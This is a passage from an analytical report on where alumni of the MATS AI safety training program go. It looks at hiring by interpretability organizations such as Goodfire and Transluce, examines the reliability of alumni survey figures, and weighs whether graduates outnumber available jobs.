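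None of these employers asks for a doctorate or published papers in its advertisements. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that about 15% of MATS fellows already have doctorates and 20% have no bachelor's degree, and that their median age is 27. But an employer that doesn't ask for a doctorate may still want several years of experience. Goodfire expects fellows to carry out a research project independently, which many people learn to do during a doctorate. Kidd thinks many newcomers should stay in academia and finish their doctorates.

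Employers seem to have shifted their emphasis from knowledge of interpretability to experience with large models. Some of this shift reflects differences between the employers, since Apollo was testing ideas on tiny networks while Goodfire and Transluce study much larger ones. Even so, a course on probes and sparse autoencoders gives newcomers less of an advantage than it did in 2023, when few people knew how to use them.

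Goodfire's fellows have to work in San Francisco, and the company normally does not sponsor new visas for them, so many of the people who train in London can't apply. Transluce, however, is willing to sponsor visas.

### How some researchers got there

Nina Panickssery followed the usual route closely. At MATS in summer 2023, Panickssery worked with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic on steering the language model Llama 2. The resulting paper won an award at a leading conference on language research, and Panickssery joined Anthropic as a research scientist, according to MATS.

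Jesse Hoogland went from MATS to founding Timaeus. At MATS, also with Hubinger, he became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He then helped organize two conferences, which led to Timaeus's current research agenda. Marius Hobbhahn had worked on a doctorate in machine learning and done independent research before he attended MATS in the winter of 2022–23, a few months before Apollo's launch. He says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because founders need to know and trust each other and MATS gave them time to see each other's work.

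Kidd calls people like Hoogland, Hobbhahn and Simplex's Paul Riechers "connectors" because they turn theoretical ideas into new experimental research. He says employers almost never advertise for connectors. Most want "iterators", who are good at running experiments within an existing research program. Founding an organization may therefore have been the most realistic way for connectors to work on their own ideas.

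Transluce's founders did not need a training program because they were already experienced researchers. Sarah Schwettmann has a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences from MIT and studied biological neural networks before artificial ones. Before they started Transluce, she was a research scientist at MIT and Jacob Steinhardt was a professor at Berkeley. A newcomer would struggle to follow this route, because donors were backing researchers with established reputations.

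Other people came from large AI companies. Goodfire's Tom McGrath came from DeepMind, and Neil Chowdhury worked on safety at OpenAI before joining Transluce's founding team. Goodfire says its staff includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at DeepMind and OpenAI, professors on leave, and engineers from OpenAI, Google and Palantir. Such people could start work immediately, so a startup that hired them had less need for people new to the field.

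Some doctoral students are hired before they finish. One respondent to a 2024 MATS survey was about to pause a doctorate to join Hubinger's team at Anthropic. Johannes Treutlein attended MATS in 2022, started a doctorate at Berkeley and was working at Anthropic by 2024. He had already written a paper with Hubinger, his MATS mentor, before he joined. Neither job was in interpretability.

People also leave the new organizations. Joseph Bloom, for example, studied computational biology and statistics, then worked with Nanda at MATS, wrote the SAELens library and helped run Decode Research. He now leads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

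### What the alumni figures show

MATS has published several figures on what its alumni do:

| Source | People covered | Share working in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, early to mid-2024 | 72 alumni of the first four programs (46% responded) | 78%: 49% in jobs or internships, 29% independent |
| Survey, third quarter of 2025 | 123 alumni who chose to answer | "50–80%+", depending on the program |
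| Kidd, January 2026 | 446 fellows | 80%, including independent researchers with grants |
| MATS, 2026 | Alumni from before 2026 | 75% |

All four figures cover AI safety as a whole, so they don't show how many alumni have interpretability jobs. The 2024 survey's main category, "Working/interning on AI alignment/control", combines interpretability with other alignment and control work. MATS adds only that an interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among those who planned to continue in research.

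The low response rate also makes these figures uncertain. The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, which implies a total of about 157. About 35 respondents (49%) had jobs or internships in alignment. The true share among all alumni could range from 22%, if none of the 85 who didn't answer had such a position, to 76%, if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but people with good news are usually more willing to answer. The analysis of the 2025 survey warns of the same bias and recommends treating its results as an upper bound.

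The figures in *Where do MATS alumni go?* are also unclear. Its table lists 83% to 100% of each group at AI safety organizations and 50% to 100% at frontier AI companies, while the text gives the share at AI safety nonprofits or companies as 50% to 80% or more. The categories may overlap, or the table may contain an error. Either way, the table is a poor basis for estimating how many alumni went to large AI companies.

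In the 2024 survey, just over half of the respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Since joining MATS, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a forum post. Not everyone wanted to do independent research. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found that "working with short term grants is too stressful".

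The later figures may be more reliable. MATS said in 2024 that it was researching where each alumnus had ended up, since that information is usually public. If the 75% figure comes from this research, it does not depend on who chose to answer a survey. But MATS still decides which jobs count as AI safety, and it has an interest in a high number because donors fund it to produce safety researchers.

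MATS also says that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, it names Apollo, Timaeus, Simplex and Leap Labs among them. These startups are the clearest link between MATS and the new interpretability organizations. MATS also lists Goodfire, Apollo and FAR.AI among the organizations that have hired its alumni, but gives no numbers.

### More graduates than posts

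Critics had worried since at least 2023 that training programs would produce more researchers than there were jobs. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) called this concern real and important.

The available numbers are rough, but they suggest that the critics were right about interpretability. If 75% of the 446 fellows whom Kidd counted in January 2026 work in AI safety, that is about 335 people. A generous estimate of the jobs at the new organizations looks like this:

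| Organization | Largest plausible number |
|---|---|
| Goodfire | 200 |
| Transluce | 20 |
| FAR.AI, technical staff only | 20 |
| Leap Labs | 10 |
| Guide Labs | 7 |
| Decode Research | 3 |
| Total | 260 |

The employee count for Goodfire is 200, the top of the 51 to 200 range given in a job-site copy of Goodfire's *Research Fellow* (2025). Transluce's count comes from Built In's *Transluce*. Timaeus and Simplex would add some jobs, but both are small, and Apollo no longer has an interpretability team.

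So even if these organizations had hired only MATS alumni for every role, they probably could not have employed all 335. The number they did employ must be much lower, because Goodfire also recruited from large companies and universities and took on several researchers from Apollo, and most of FAR.AI's and Transluce's recent work is on other subjects. Summify's *MATS (Machine Learning and Alignment Theory Scholars)*, a machine-written summary of an interview, calls MATS a pathway for many of Goodfire's full-time staff. That may be true, but "many" could mean ten people or fifty.

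The training programs keep growing. MATS's total rose by 185 between January and September 2026, more than Eric Ho's 2025 guess at the number of full-time interpretability researchers worldwide. The 185 work on subjects ranging from interpretability to biosecurity and policy, so only some of them would have wanted an interpretability job. But new interpretability organizations usually hire only a few people at a time. Goodfire planned to take "several" fellows in fall 2025, and Transluce advertised for someone to help it grow from 15 employees to more than 30.

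Competition for openings is probably increasing across AI safety. Kidd cites an estimate that the field grows by about 25% a year, while applications to MATS grow by 40% to 70%. If openings grow at the same rate as the field and applications grow by 50% a year, applications per opening rise by 20% a year, or about 73% in three years. Some of these applications are from repeat applicants, so the number of newcomers may be growing more slowly.

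Kidd disagrees that the main problem is a lack of jobs. Hiring managers tell him they have money and work but can't find good enough people. Some managers already supervise 10 to 20 people, so they want recruits who can soon lead projects or teams. He thinks this is why many people still can't get hired after brief retraining.

This account is plausible for experienced researchers, whom every organization seems to want. But it does not help newcomers, because a job that requires someone who can soon manage a team is not really open to people just out of a 12-week program. The field can have too few senior people and too many junior ones at the same time. Employers could reduce both problems by training more juniors themselves, but that would take more of their overworked managers' time.

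### Where the others went

The new organizations therefore can't have employed most of the newcomers. They mattered more to a small number of founders, who created jobs for themselves and a few colleagues.

Large AI companies have probably hired more researchers than the new interpretability organizations. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year, while FAR.AI was doubling. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, as many people as the highest estimate of Goodfire's staff. However, the fellowships last four months and cover several areas of safety research besides interpretability, and not every fellow stays. Higher pay must also attract people. Kidd estimates that a junior software engineer at a leading company earns about $350,000. FAR.AI's research scientists earned roughly $100,000 to $170,000, though he thought FAR.AI might have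 raised its salaries recently.

The 13 alumni featured on MATS's program page show a similar pattern. Three work at Anthropic, and only two, Hobbhahn and Hoogland, work at organizations covered here, both as founders. MATS presumably chose these people to attract applicants, so they are not a representative sample, and the claim that *most* alumni joined large AI companies remains unproven.

Many of the rest are in other safety work. MATS lists employers such as the evaluator METR, Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and several university groups. Some of their staff may use interpretability even though it isn't their main job. Bloom's government team, for example, works on interpretability and other ways of monitoring models.

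Few MATS alumni seem to have gone on to make AI more capable. Only one of the 72 respondents to MATS's 2024 survey reported such work, and two others reported it after MATS had finished its analysis. The true number is probably higher, because alumni doing such work might be embarrassed to tell a safety program. By MATS's latest count, a quarter of its earlier alumni work outside AI safety. Some of them may be finishing degrees or doing unrelated research, as several respondents reported in 2024, and may still return to the field.

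The alumni figures also leave out the largest group of newcomers, the applicants who were turned down. In summer 2026, about 2,000 of the 2,200 applicants to MATS received neither an offer nor a place on the waiting list. Some will get in later, since MATS encourages people to reapply, and others will find work without it. But a 75% success rate among people who passed such strict selection is a poor guide to the chances of someone just starting to learn interpretability.
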